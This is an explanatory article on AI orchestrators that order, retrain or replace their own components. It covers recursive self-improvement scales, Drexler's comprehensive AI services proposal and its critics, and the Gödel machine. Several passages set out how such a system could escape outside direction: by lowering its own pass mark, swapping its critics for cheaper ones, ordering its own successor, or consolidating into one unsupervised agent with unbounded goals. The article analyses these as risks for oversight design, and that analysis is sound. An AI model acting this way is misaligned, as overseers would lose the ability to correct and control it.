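# AI orchestrators that order, retrain or replace their own components

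## How a coordinating system can order, retrain and replace its parts

An AI orchestrator divides a task into pieces, assigns each piece to another AI system, called a component, and combines the results. A component can be a large general model, a small specialist one or a sub-agent that exists for a few minutes. Many components are services, meaning that each performs a bounded task for a client within set limits on resources and time. Some services design, train, test or upgrade other AI systems. An orchestrator with access to these development services can order new components as well as use the ones it already has.

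If the new components include better development services or a better orchestrator, the whole system may improve itself even though no part rewrites its own code. It is unclear whether this makes it a self-modifying agent, meaning a goal-directed system that changes its own program, including the part that decides on changes. It is also unclear which limits on ordering, testing and installing components would keep the system under external direction, with no control over its own goals, acceptance tests, budgets or shutdown. Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal for services that develop services treated the subject as theory. By July 2026, Chen, Wang and Qu could list, in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, several ways in which AI systems already take part in their own improvement, including revising their outputs, training on data they generate and, increasingly, doing AI research.

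### A commission in six steps

A company that sells kitchen appliances might use an orchestrator to run its support desk. When a customer writes in Portuguese that a dishwasher stops halfway through its cycle, the orchestrator sends the message to a translation component, then sends the English text to a component that searches the repair manuals. It passes the relevant manual pages to a drafting component and sends the draft back to the translator. Each week, an evaluator, which may be automatic tests, a grading model, people or a mixture, scores a sample of replies. If 90 of 100 English replies pass but only 70 of 100 Portuguese ones do, the orchestrator orders a better translator.

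Such an order is a commission, and it has six steps: notice a shortfall, write the order, then build, test, install and use the component. The first step is harder than it looks because the 20-point gap shows up in replies that pass through three components. The translator may be weak, or the search component may fail on the product names that the translator returns. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) name this as a main obstacle in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents. They note that a bottleneck can lie in any component or in the way components interact, and that noisy feedback can lead a system to update a part that wasn't causing the problem.

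The written order turns the diagnosis into a specification, such as a translator that brings the Portuguese pass rate to 88 percent, costs no more than two cents a message and takes no more than 40 hours of processor time to produce. Whoever sets the pass mark also decides what counts as "better" in every later step. The development service then builds the translator, and the orchestrator does not need to know how. The service may edit the existing translator's instructions, train its model further on a few thousand corrected replies, or start from a different model.

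At the testing step, the evaluator scores the candidate on messages that the builder has not seen. A fair test also compares the candidate with a simpler alternative, the old component with more computation for each answer. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on a machine for constructing agents, cites an experiment in which automatically rewriting the software around a model did not consistently beat giving the model more computation when both methods had the same feedback and computing budget. The gains from rewriting also carried over poorly to unfamiliar tasks.

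During installation, the new translator replaces the old one or runs beside it, perhaps handling one message in twenty at first. Even a translator that passes every translation test can do damage at this stage, for instance by choosing more formal wording that the search component handles badly. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) therefore calls for regression tests, which check that old abilities survive, along with separate versions and a way to restore the previous one. Finally, the translator goes into use on real messages, and the orchestrator relies on the scores of those messages when it next looks for a shortfall.

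An orchestrator that asks a component to redo one bad reply has not commissioned a change to that component. If it sends a clumsy translation back to the translator for correction, the customer gets a better answer but the system stays the same. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction, counting an improvement as lasting only when the revision changes something that later tasks reuse.

### Four depths of change

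The development service can make changes at four depths. The shallowest changes are to a component's instructions and tools, such as a longer prompt, a glossary of appliance parts or access to a dictionary. The second level is the scaffold, the software around a model that turns it into an agent. A change to the scaffold's code could make the translator check every part number against the catalogue before it answers. The third level is the weights, the learned numbers inside the model, which only training changes. The deepest changes are to the orchestrator that issues orders, the development services that fill them, or the evaluator that judges them.

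A person can read a new instruction in a minute and new scaffold code in an afternoon, but nobody reads a change to several billion weights that way. Evidence about retraining therefore comes mostly from tests, so the evaluator matters more the deeper an order goes. The fourth depth differs from the others because it includes the evaluator itself.

Depth has little to do with the size of a change. Lowering the pass mark from 88 to 80 means editing one number, yet it belongs to the fourth depth, while months of retraining the translator belong to the third. The deepest kind of change doesn't require new weights either. STOP, a 2024 program that *Dalek* describes, has an "improver" that optimizes any program it receives against a measure of success, and then receives its own code as input. The model behind it never changes. Average performance rose from one iteration to the next when that model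 was GPT-4, but fell with weaker models. All of them had the same permission to edit the improver, so permission alone explains little about the outcome.

Liu and colleagues divide the field in nearly the same way. They separate the model, the "harness" (roughly the instructions, tools and scaffold), the environment and the improver. The environment, meaning the tasks and learning conditions an agent meets, is not a separate depth here. When a development service writes new practice tasks for the translator, it is choosing training material, and the lasting change is in the weights.

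### Closed loops and recursive ones

A loop is closed when the system itself decides every step, from noticing the shortfall to using the replacement. In practice, closure is a matter of degree. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) defines it as the extent to which a system generates its tasks, obtains feedback, selects updates and commits changes without outside intervention. It adds that closure need not increase along with the other dimensions of self-improvement.

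Recursive improvement requires that the gains of one round make the system better at producing the gains of the next. Imagine that the support desk commissions a new translator every Sunday night without any employee taking part, so the loop is closed. After fifty weeks the Portuguese may be excellent, but the orchestrator still writes its orders by the same rules, the same service fills them and the same evaluator judges them. Getting better at translating complaints does not make the system better at training translators. This is repeated optimization. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that it does not by itself establish recursive improvement. On their reading of published studies, some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but none has shown reliable acceleration.

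A loop can also be open and recursive, as when people in a laboratory approve every step but each new coding model speeds up work on the next.

Liu and colleagues put one round of improvement in a single line:

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾( X⁽ᵏ⁾ ; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾ )

X is the thing being improved at version k, Φ is the feedback about it, and I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. On Sunday nights at the support desk, X changes but I stays the same in every round. Recursion requires I to change too, and for the better. An improver can change without improving. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 classification, whose lowest class, plain self-modification, includes polymorphic viruses, which alter their own code without gaining any ability.

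Better products do not prove a better improver, since they may come from more data or a larger budget. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on robots, describes a cleaner test, which compares the learners that the old and new training procedures produce from the same untrained learner, with matched resources and the same evaluation. For the support desk, this would mean giving last year's development service and this year's the same raw model, messages and 40 hours. In the paper's harder test, the updated improver must also revise itself, and the revised version must outperform it. Hardly any commercial systems keep their old improvers for such comparisons, which is one reason claims of recursion are difficult to settle.

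A coordinating system can order, retrain and replace its parts without being a program that edits itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explicitly says that recursive improvement can run through a distributed arrangement of AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines the idea as one AI system creating a better one, which creates a better one in turn. Whether the arrangement modifies "itself" then depends on what one counts as part of it. An orchestrator considered alone is only ordering translators from outside services. But if the system includes the orchestrator, the development services and the evaluator, and an order can change any of the three, the system is changing its own program. To meet the definition of a self-modifying agent, it would also have to be goal-directed as a whole, which does not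 follow from how its parts are connected.

### What a round gains

Suppose the first round of commissions adds 10 points to a measure with no ceiling, such as an index of cases resolved per dollar. If each later round gains half as much as the one before, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20, reaching 19.98 after ten rounds. If each later round instead gains 1.1 times as much as the one before, the gains run 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and the total after ten rounds is about 159. For a ratio r other than 1, the total after n rounds is 10 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), which approaches a limit only if r is below 1.

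A loop's early speed is a poor guide to whether its gains will shrink or grow. If a loop gains 30 points in the first round and each later gain is 80% of the one before, it has added about 101 points after five rounds. A loop that starts with a gain of 10 points and increases that gain by 10% each round has added 61 by then, and its total moves ahead in the ninth round.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold with a fuller model, in which the quantity that matters is

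R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later AI research, χ is the share of that effect that survives the development pipeline, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small extra gain made today grows over later development cycles if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. This R is different from the ratio r in the example. A loop can be recursive and still fade if problems get harder faster than the feedback can compensate. Burtsev also finds that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that R is above 1, because more computers or researchers can speed up progress without changing the threshold.

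Testing and installing affect the factor χ, the share of the effect that survives the pipeline. If a is 1.5 times σ, R is 1.2 when 80% of the effect survives, but 0.9 when only 60% does, which is too low for amplification. In Burtsev's account, human review need not lower χ if people evaluate and integrate the results efficiently, and a fully automatic pipeline can have a low χ if its products keep failing their tests.

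Burtsev then extends the model to several laboratories, firms or countries that pass improvements to one another, and shows that the group can amplify gains even when no member does so alone. The same algebra applies to an orchestrator and a development service. Suppose that neither improves itself, but a better development service builds better orchestrators, with a strength of 1.2 relative to how much harder the problem gets, and a better orchestrator writes orders that improve the development service, with a strength of 1.0. These figures are invented. Ignoring delays, whether the pair amplifies gains depends on the square root of the product of the two strengths, which is about 1.1. Because this is above 1, the pair amplifies gains that neither part could amplify by itself. A rule against self-editing, applied to each part separately, would therefore not rule out self-amplification in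 the system as a whole.

### Three questions and a five-level scale

Three questions are enough to compare systems that otherwise look very different:

- What may an order change? The answer is one or more of the four depths.
- Who decides each step? For each of the six steps it may be a person, the orchestrator, or another system that the orchestrator cannot alter.
- Does one round make the next better? Only a comparison of old and new improvers on equal terms answers this well.

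Rules on who may order, test and install a component are in effect attempts to fix the answers to the first two in advance.

The best-known published scale comes from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a roadmap posted on September 10, 2026 and revised five days later by 35 Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. It sorts recursive self-improvement into five levels. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) and, in Chinese, Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026) both summarize the scale. The right-hand column applies the levels to the support desk.

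| Level | What the AI system does | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | Engineers write the retraining recipe and the system runs it |
| 2 | Finds its weak spots and chooses the remedy | The system traces the failures to the translator and picks retraining over a new prompt |
| 3 | Decides what to learn next | The system chooses to gather examples of Brazilian repair slang |
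| 4 | Turns feedback from deployment into lasting changes | Customers' corrections permanently alter the translator |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process | The system changes how it diagnoses, orders and tests, and its successors keep the new method |

The researchers placed 491 existing papers on this ladder. They put 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. Huxiu puts most current work at Levels 2 and 3, slightly higher than that count suggests.

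Most of the ladder concerns who decides. What an order may change clearly matters only at the top, where the improvement process itself becomes a target. Retraining a model's weights can therefore be Level 1 work if people wrote the recipe, and the Sunday-night loop, which involves no employees, could reach Level 4 without ever changing its own orchestrator. Reaching a level also doesn't show that one round of improvement helps the next. The roadmap has a level for systems that rework their own methods, but The Rundown AI notes that sustained gains across successive generations of models remain an open problem for it.

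A system's level on the ladder also doesn't determine how much people direct it. Even at Level 5, the roadmap allows people to set objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases, although in the most radical end state that Huxiu describes, AI systems would also set goals and rewrite evaluation methods. Under the roadmap's conditions, a Level 5 support desk could redesign its whole way of commissioning translators but couldn't lower its own pass mark. A Level 2 desk could do so if it had write access to the evaluator's settings.

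## Drexler's 2019 proposal for services that develop services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, January 2019) is the fullest case that AI can improve without any system rewriting its own program. Drexler expected very capable AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new ones. In time, the collection could do whatever people expected of a single superintelligent machine. The proposal is called comprehensive AI services (CAIS), where "comprehensive" replaces the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI that can handle any intellectual task.

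In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo compared Eric Drexler's AI proposal to the work on nanotechnology that had made Drexler known. Drexler promoted nanotechnology as precise manufacturing at the scale of atoms rather than as tiny machines that copy themselves. Similarly, his AI services are produced by something like a factory and don't need to reproduce. Drexler wrote the report between late 2016 and late 2018, mostly in reply to discussions among AI safety researchers. It appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model.

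### Improvement without a self

Drexler argued that an intelligence explosion could happen without a self-improving agent. The statistician I. J. Good had described such an explosion in the 1960s, writing that machines better than people at intellectual work "could design even better machines". Later writers on AI risk mostly imagined a single agent with goals in the world that keeps improving its own program.

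The argument for an intelligence explosion rests mostly on one premise, that advances in AI can speed up and eventually automate any human task. The parts of AI research that people still do by hand are human tasks, so AI can eventually automate those too. The argument doesn't require an agent, and it leaves the pace open. By 2017 researchers already had automatic methods for tuning training settings, searching for network architectures and discovering better rules for updating a network's weights. People still had to define the space that each search covered, and Drexler expected this dependence on human insight to last for some time. He calls the process "asymptotically recursive" because the human share of the work can shrink toward zero without having to reach it.

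In Drexler's proposal, no single machine sits at the centre of AI research. The research consists of jobs such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for architectures and designing chips. These jobs exchange results but otherwise proceed separately, and none of them requires competence at everything. Specialized tools can take them over one at a time, and each better tool speeds up the work that produces the next. Drexler finds "no locus of activity" in this process that corresponds to self-improvement. Treating all the jobs together as one agent wouldn't remove any of them, but it would add the requirement that they work as a tightly integrated, autonomous whole, which is harder to build. On this view, development can produce agents but doesn't need them.

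Drexler then separates products from the systems that develop them. A translation service in daily use does not need the system that trained it, which may use far more data and computing power than any translation does. Each released version can be a fixed piece of software, so developers can test exactly what customers will use. One engineering-minded reader of Drexler's later work remarked that a program that keeps rewriting itself would fail acceptance testing, because nobody could be certain that the delivered product was still the tested one.

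Drexler supports this separation by distinguishing learning from competence. People do both with the same brain and tend to confuse them. But an expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems, and AI developers routinely produce systems that perform well without learning from what they do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who published a widely read summary of the report, thought this missed the worrying case. A system with fixed weights can still learn or plan while in use, especially if it can write to an external memory. Shah's point holds for many of today's agents, whose notes and tools change from task to task. Freezing a component's weights prevents change at one of the four depths, but its instructions and scaffold can still change.

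Finally, Drexler treats developing a capability as implementing a system that provides it, and the service that implements the system can itself remain exactly the same. For software, he sees no difference in kind between learning and building, though the two naturally seem different for people, who change their own brains when they learn to program and change the computer when they program it. General intelligence then becomes an open-ended ability to supply new capabilities on demand, which a pool of development services can have even if no single service does.

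Apart from safety, replacement has a practical advantage over self-editing because developers can pool experience from many copies. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, collect experience from the whole fleet, train centrally, test the result and send it out, rather than having each car learn to drive from its own mistakes. With N copies at work, gathering a given amount of experience takes about 1/N of the time, and each copy bears 1/N of the training cost. If a support desk's translator mishandles a particular appliance error message about once every four years, and 200 companies use the same translator, their shared development service will encounter that message about once a week.

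Drexler also argues that a machine must be good at building AI systems before it can improve itself to a superhuman level. Its developers could use that skill to improve their ordinary research well before the machine had the broader abilities needed to seize control, and they would have little reason to confine the skill to an opaque agent. He also doesn't expect strong optimization to make the resulting components pursue goals beyond their tasks. Optimizing a system for a bounded task, with a penalty for wasted resources, removes whatever the task doesn't need, so such components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument works for a translator, but it's less obvious for a component whose task is to decide what else to build.

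### What the argument concedes

Drexler acknowledges weak points in his argument, and they apply more to orchestrators than to translators. For example, he accepts that people may naturally call a process "self modification" if new code automatically replaces the previous version and it is convenient to regard the whole process as internal to the system. He doesn't claim that this can't happen, but he objects to taking it as the default model because pooled development usually gives better results.

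Drexler also concedes that his case for AI improvement without a self-improving agent rests on loosely coupled tasks. He warns that "tightly coupled configurations of R&D components" might give rise to radically unsafe agent behaviour that nobody intended. Using individually stable components does not rule this out, since developers can assemble them into mechanisms of any generality. He expects developers to notice and avoid the unsafe configurations, which he considers easier than confining a self-modifying agent that may be working against the people confining it. This comparison is probably right, though it assumes that the unsafe configurations become apparent early and at small scale.

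Drexler concedes that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Services that can build any AI system could also build dangerous agents, so they would make such agents easier to create. Because so many people want to create AGI, he thinks it will probably emerge as a branch of service development unless somebody actively prevents it. He also thinks people may deliberately build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as making money, and considers these a particularly difficult problem.

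### An orchestrator that can place orders

The proposal does not rule out an orchestrator that can commission other services. Drexler describes services that coordinate others and are themselves clients of narrower services. A complete system would offer a seamless interface to all of them and behave much as people once imagined a well-aligned AGI agent would. It is harder to say whether such an orchestrator meets his conditions for calling the process self-modification.

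At the support desk, the first condition fails if an engineer decides whether to install each new translator the orchestrator orders, because nothing replaces the old version automatically. It holds if every candidate that passes its tests goes straight into use. The second condition depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The company's accountant may see a purchase where a customer sees one system that has changed. What is "convenient" is a weak basis for a safety distinction, since the same events take place under either description. Drexler observes that drawing a boundary around a system doesn't simplify its contents, and by the same reasoning, leaving the boundary out doesn't make them safer.

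If the desk's orchestrator orders a better orchestrator and the new one is installed automatically, the development service that builds it may remain unchanged, so Drexler's claim that building need not alter the builder still holds. But the orchestrator is the development service's client, and it has now ordered its own replacement, which will write the next order. Drexler's separation protects the builder from being changed by its products, but it doesn't cover a client that orders its own successor. The formal models of agents and successors treat that case directly.

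Drexler gives no measure of coupling. A reasonable one is how far an error or bias can spread between components before something outside the loop checks it. Suppose the desk retrains its grading model each month on replies that have passed. A new translator writes a little more formally, its replies pass, and the grader learns to score formal replies higher. Because of those scores, the orchestrator specifies more formal text for the next translator. After a year, the pass rate is excellent, but customers are receiving stiff, slightly legalistic replies. This can happen even though no component has edited itself and each has done its bounded job. A fixed set of test messages that only people can change would break the feedback loop.

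The system as a whole may not count as an agent. Drexler argues that a system made of rational agents need not itself maximize anything. For example, suppose two components can each request a small or large share of computing time. If both request a small share, each scores 3. If both request a large share, each scores 1. If only one requests a large share, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each component scores higher by requesting a large share, whatever the other does, so both do, and their combined score is 2. A single agent that maximized the combined score would have both request a small share, for a total of 6.

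But a reader pointed out to Drexler in 2023 that the example proves only that some groups of agents fail to act as one. If the orchestrator rewards both components with their combined score, each receives 6 when both are modest, 4 when one is greedy and 2 when both are. Each component now does better by being modest, whatever the other does, so the pair acts as a single maximizer would. Grading every component on one index of customer satisfaction is an ordinary management choice, and it pushes a collection of services toward acting as a unit.

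The length of the assignment also matters. Drexler's model service is episodic, like a translation service that finishes once it has translated a text. An orchestrator that runs a desk all year keeps records, compares this month with last and places orders whose benefits come later. The instruction "Bring Portuguese replies to 88 percent for under two cents a message" sets an end point, while "Keep raising customer satisfaction" is open-ended. An orchestrator that has the open-ended instruction, installs components automatically and is allowed to replace itself comes close to the self-modifying agent that Drexler wanted to make unnecessary.

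Development is easier to inspect in Drexler's system of services than in the single opaque AGI agent he criticizes, because the order, the candidate and the test results pass between separate parts, where people or other systems can examine them. Developers can also limit the information that a component receives, restart it from a saved state so that it retains nothing, or have independent critics review its proposals. People can therefore guide and monitor development without taking part in every step. However, someone has to use these controls, and an orchestrator that sets the budget for its own critics can replace them with cheaper ones.

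### Could someone simply assemble an agent?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and decision theory, disputed the proposal's order of events. Drexler hoped that superhuman services would exist for some time before comparable agents did, and that people would use the interval to prepare strong defences. Dai asked why anyone would wait, since someone could build an agent from the services, or use them to design one, as soon as they existed.

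Shah answered on Drexler's behalf that an agent could do little that the services couldn't already do, so it would give its owner no great advantage. Dai replied that it then made little sense for Drexler to devote a whole section of the report to defending the world against such agents. Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected agents to need some discovery that services didn't. The report supports that reading, because Drexler lists the need for "conceptual breakthroughs" as a feature of AGI agents but not of services.

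Dai proposed connecting a service that makes plans to a service that carries them out, and giving both internet access so that they could hire any other services they needed. Building this machine seemed to involve no extra difficulty. Shah thought that Drexler wouldn't call it an AGI agent, because no training process would have aimed the whole machine at one long-term goal, and its goal would depend on what someone asked the planner for. A person could also read the plan before the executor received it. Shah conceded that this difference didn't clearly solve any major problem.

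Dai's machine is very nearly an orchestrator that can order new components, since its planner works out what is missing and its executor orders it. Drexler had already granted that services would make dangerous agents easier to build, so the two differ mainly over how soon that would happen. The development of large language models has supported Dai's view. Drexler wrote in 2023 that these models made general agentic systems seem more directly accessible than he had thought, and that such systems would probably be built even though services had reduced their value.

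Demand for AGI agents may also be stronger than Drexler allowed. He found no compelling reason to want one, since customers want translations, designs and medical care, all of which services can supply. Another reader of the 2023 reassessment replied that an owner who wants more money, and doesn't care how it is made, has every reason to want an agent that will earn it unsupervised. Drexler himself worried about this kind of money-maximizer. It would also have reason to use development services, since better components would earn more.

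### Whether the parts stay separate

Shah agreed that services would come first but doubted that they would last. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from separately designed parts. Shah expected the same to happen elsewhere once there was enough data, computing power and model capacity. He was closer to Drexler on whether the integrated systems would pursue long-term goals. He thought they might well stay specialized in bounded tasks, but still worried that training could produce a component with an internal search for goals of its own.

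Drexler told Shah that the efficiency of unified agents was an illusion created by hiding the machinery in an opaque box. He makes the same argument in the report, saying that open-ended self-improvement must be functionally equivalent to fully automated AI research, whatever it is called, because all the jobs still have to get done. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an agent is simpler to build, but a weaker one to Shah, who claimed that a training process can find better internal divisions of labour than engineers can, and that an opaque system may work well because nobody had to specify what goes on inside it.

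Ngo argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. He gives his own critique as an example of a task that is hard to divide, because writing it required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and another could write the critique. A single language model now does both, which supports his view.

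People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, and Ngo expected AI services to overlap in the same way, so that merging them would save effort. A merged system that could pick up new tasks quickly, as people do, wouldn't need retraining for each one, which would make many commissions unnecessary. For example, a desk whose model learns Brazilian repair slang from ten examples in its instructions doesn't need to order a new translator. There is then no order, candidate or test report for anyone to inspect.

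Ngo's more troubling argument supposes Drexler is right that the system consists of services. Companies would still want to remove people wherever they slow the work down. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on how another carries it out, the executive has no function. The narrow systems then consolidate into one that decides and acts, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threat models, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

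Something must also combine the services. Ngo calls this an overseer. It would need to understand the world broadly, make plans, and probably run for very long episodes to carry out and monitor complicated plans. If it has goals, it can use the bounded services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would reply by dividing the overseer into bounded services too, in which case their real disagreement is about how well the divided version would compete.

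The support desk example suggests that an overseer is hardest to divide where it has to weigh quality against cost. One service could look for faults, another could write orders and a third could keep the accounts, but something still has to decide whether a five-point gain in Portuguese is worth an extra cent per message. If people fix that exchange rate, they set the direction and the rest of the overseer's work divides fairly easily. If a component learns the rate from results, that component sets the direction and is still acting as the overseer.

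Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on technology, had argued that AI built as a tool tends to give way to AI that acts as an agent, and a commenter raised this argument against Drexler. As Shah recalled it, agents win because they can optimize things that tools can't, including their own cognition. Shah replied that the collection of services in Drexler's model gets the same benefit, because some services exist to improve the cognition of others, but still expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services. A system that matches a self-improving agent by ordering better versions of its own parts is also hard to distinguish from such an agent.

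### After large language models

Drexler reviewed the report in 2023 and judged that its abstract model of AI development fitted events quite well, although the technology was nothing like what he had anticipated. He had expected specialized systems for specialized services, but a single kind of model could translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code. He concluded that generality makes specialization easier, because a general model adapts readily to a narrow role.

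Several of Drexler's updates count against his original argument. He thought the breadth of abilities in a single model significantly, though not decisively, weakened his claim that AGI agents would be more complex than services. He was also concerned that language models, which can imitate all kinds of people, could readily act like the worst kind of agent, regardless of theories about rational systems. He thought events supported his view of recursive improvement, because people were using language models to generate training data and feedback for other language models, and no model was rewriting itself. Fast, strongly recursive progress in basic research had not yet happened.

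*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, accepts much of the proposal. Its main criticism is that the report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The report had given the impression that each task in the economy would have a separate model, trained from scratch.

At a present-day support desk, the translator, the drafting component and the orchestrator may be one foundation model with three sets of instructions. Because they share all their weights, an order to retrain the translator also retrains the orchestrator, unless the development service confines the change to a copy or a small add-on. There is little in Drexler's 2019 proposal about this arrangement, in which the tasks can be loosely coupled even though the same model performs them all.

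### Orchestrators in the later essays

Drexler has since returned to the subject on his own site, with language models now in the coordinating role. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) proposes that RSI should stand for "Recursive Systems Improvement" instead of recursive self-improvement. In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he argues that this process has already begun, because AI tools make research easier and some of that research produces better tools. Deep learning took off partly because software such as Theano automated the calculus that researchers used to work out by hand for each new family of models.

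Drexler notes that relieving one bottleneck does little, while relieving all of them would be a revolution. For example, a 100-day project might spend 40 days on coding, 30 on training runs, 20 on preparing data and 10 on reading. Making the coding ten times faster would cut the project to 64 days, while making everything ten times faster would cut it to 10. A research process can therefore adopt impressive tools for years with modest results, then speed up sharply as the last slow steps become faster.

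This idea of recursion is looser than one based on comparing old and new improvers on equal terms, and *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* supports it with examples rather than such comparisons. By Burtsev's measure, the feedback could fade even if friction fell every year, provided research problems got harder more quickly. The weaker claim is also easier to believe. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists as one insight from Drexler's recent writing that recursive improvement looks far more inevitable than recursive self-improvement.

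Drexler's only reply in the later essay to Shah's prediction that the parts will merge is a footnote, where he writes that "strenuous, intelligent, and (in my view) probably adequate effort" now opposes a collapse into one opaque agent. He doesn't identify the effort. In 2019 he had argued that nobody had much reason to build the unified agent, whereas this reply relies partly on people working to prevent it. A companion essay, *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, concludes that as AI makes development easier, the question of what to build first becomes more pressing for research policy than the question of what anyone can build.

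*Orchestrating Intelligence* makes the economic case for keeping components separate. The computation needed to train a model grows roughly with its size multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text also grows with size, so the computation rises with the square of size. The computation used to train one model of 500 billion parameters, or weights, could instead train 100 models of 50 billion or 10,000 models of 5 billion. Together these would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters as the large one, respectively.

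The comparison somewhat overstates the specialists' combined knowledge, because each of them has to relearn grammar and common knowledge. If half of every 5-billion-parameter model held material common to all of them, their distinct content would still be about 50 times the large model's size, instead of 100. Drexler thinks the main obstacles are the expertise needed to create good specialists and the effort needed to coordinate them, and he expects AI to reduce both. He points to Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. NovelSeek, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, develops training methods and architectures for particular scientific tasks, and Drexler suggests that systems like it could extend both systems like Biomni and themselves. His evidence that industry as a whole is reorganizing in this way is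 much weaker, and includes a footnote of AI-written text that he says he didn't verify and asks readers not to cite.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler warns that an orchestrating model with very little ability of its own could still command AI resources on an enormous scale. Testing the orchestrator alone would therefore miss most of what it can bring about, and a safety rule that applies only above some level of individual capability might never cover it. He also notes that an orchestrator needs to ask good questions more than it needs to know the answers, so developers could help control it by filtering what it learns and giving it only selective access to outside resources.

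Drexler also expects components to exchange vectors, the lists of numbers that models use internally, instead of text. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that orchestrated systems are easier to understand because their interfaces are explicit. A supervisor can read an order in English but would need further tools to interpret one made up of several thousand numbers, even if the interface is just as clearly defined.

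Speed raises a similar difficulty. Drexler foresees AI systems that identify which specialists they lack, create the training data, train the models and integrate them, with no person involved between the first step and the last. Where performance measures are good and risks are low, he foresees the whole cycle shrinking from months to hours. In 2019 he expected people to hand over quick tactical decisions and keep the strategic ones, because strategy can wait for human judgment. Choosing a system's components once a quarter looks like strategy, but his reasoning about speed favours leaving the choice to the orchestrator if it has to be made several times in an afternoon.

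## The Gödel machine and formal models of agents that build successors

Drexler's proposal leaves open the case of a client that orders its own replacement. Formal work on self-modification covers this case, though it usually describes an agent editing its own code. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest version, a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite serves its goal. Because it can rewrite even the procedure that approves rewrites, the Gödel machine is the natural reference point for the term "self-modifying agent".

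### Rewriting by proof

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. The machine's goal is a formula called a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect between now and the end of its life at time T:

u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ]

The searcher works from axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. They describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, the resources that computing and acting use, what the designers know about the environment, the rules of probability and the utility function. They also describe the machine's initial software, including the searcher itself. The software can contain this description without circularity because a program can include instructions for printing its own text.

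The searcher then tries out many small programs that write proofs. Such a program can lengthen a proof only in permitted ways, such as adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording something it has observed in the machine's memory. It also proposes a rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls a "switchprog". The search ends when some proof arrives at a statement of this form:

u(switch at time t) > u(don't switch at time t)

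If enough time remains before t, the machine runs the rewrite, which may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

Most of the theory's strength comes from the right-hand side of that inequality, the value of not switching. A machine that doesn't switch goes on searching, so this value includes every better rewrite it might find later. Suppose the present code is worth 100 if it runs unchanged forever, and a rewrite worth 105 is available. If another hour of searching would find one worth 120 but lower the total by 2, waiting is worth 118, and the machine can't prove that it should switch now. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, given its axioms and utility function. The proof must also cover the effects of the first rewrite on all later ones, so the machine doesn't need a second program to oversee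 how it improves itself, or a third to oversee the second.

The Gödel machine's proofs depend on its axioms. If the axioms misdescribe a support desk's customers, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes this objection to all agents that act on proof. Such agents have to assume prior probabilities for their environment, so their proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than statistical calculation.

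The search can also be impractically slow. In phase i of Schmidhuber's procedure, a proof-writing program with prior probability P gets 2ⁱ × P steps. A program that has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and needs 1,000 steps will finish in phase 20, after at most about 2 million steps in all. One that needs as many steps but has a probability of about one in a billion won't finish until phase 40, and the total can reach 2 trillion. The machine may speed up its own searcher, but only after the slow version has proved that the change is worthwhile. Schmidhuber left open which theorems a practical machine should start with. The later Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead of proofs.

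Schmidhuber imagines some modest rewrites, such as giving the searcher a smaller share of the computing time, and some drastic ones. If the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine may delete its searcher and become stupid. A machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building itself faster hardware. This improvement starts outside the machine and is much like commissioning a new component.

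### From rewriting to ordering

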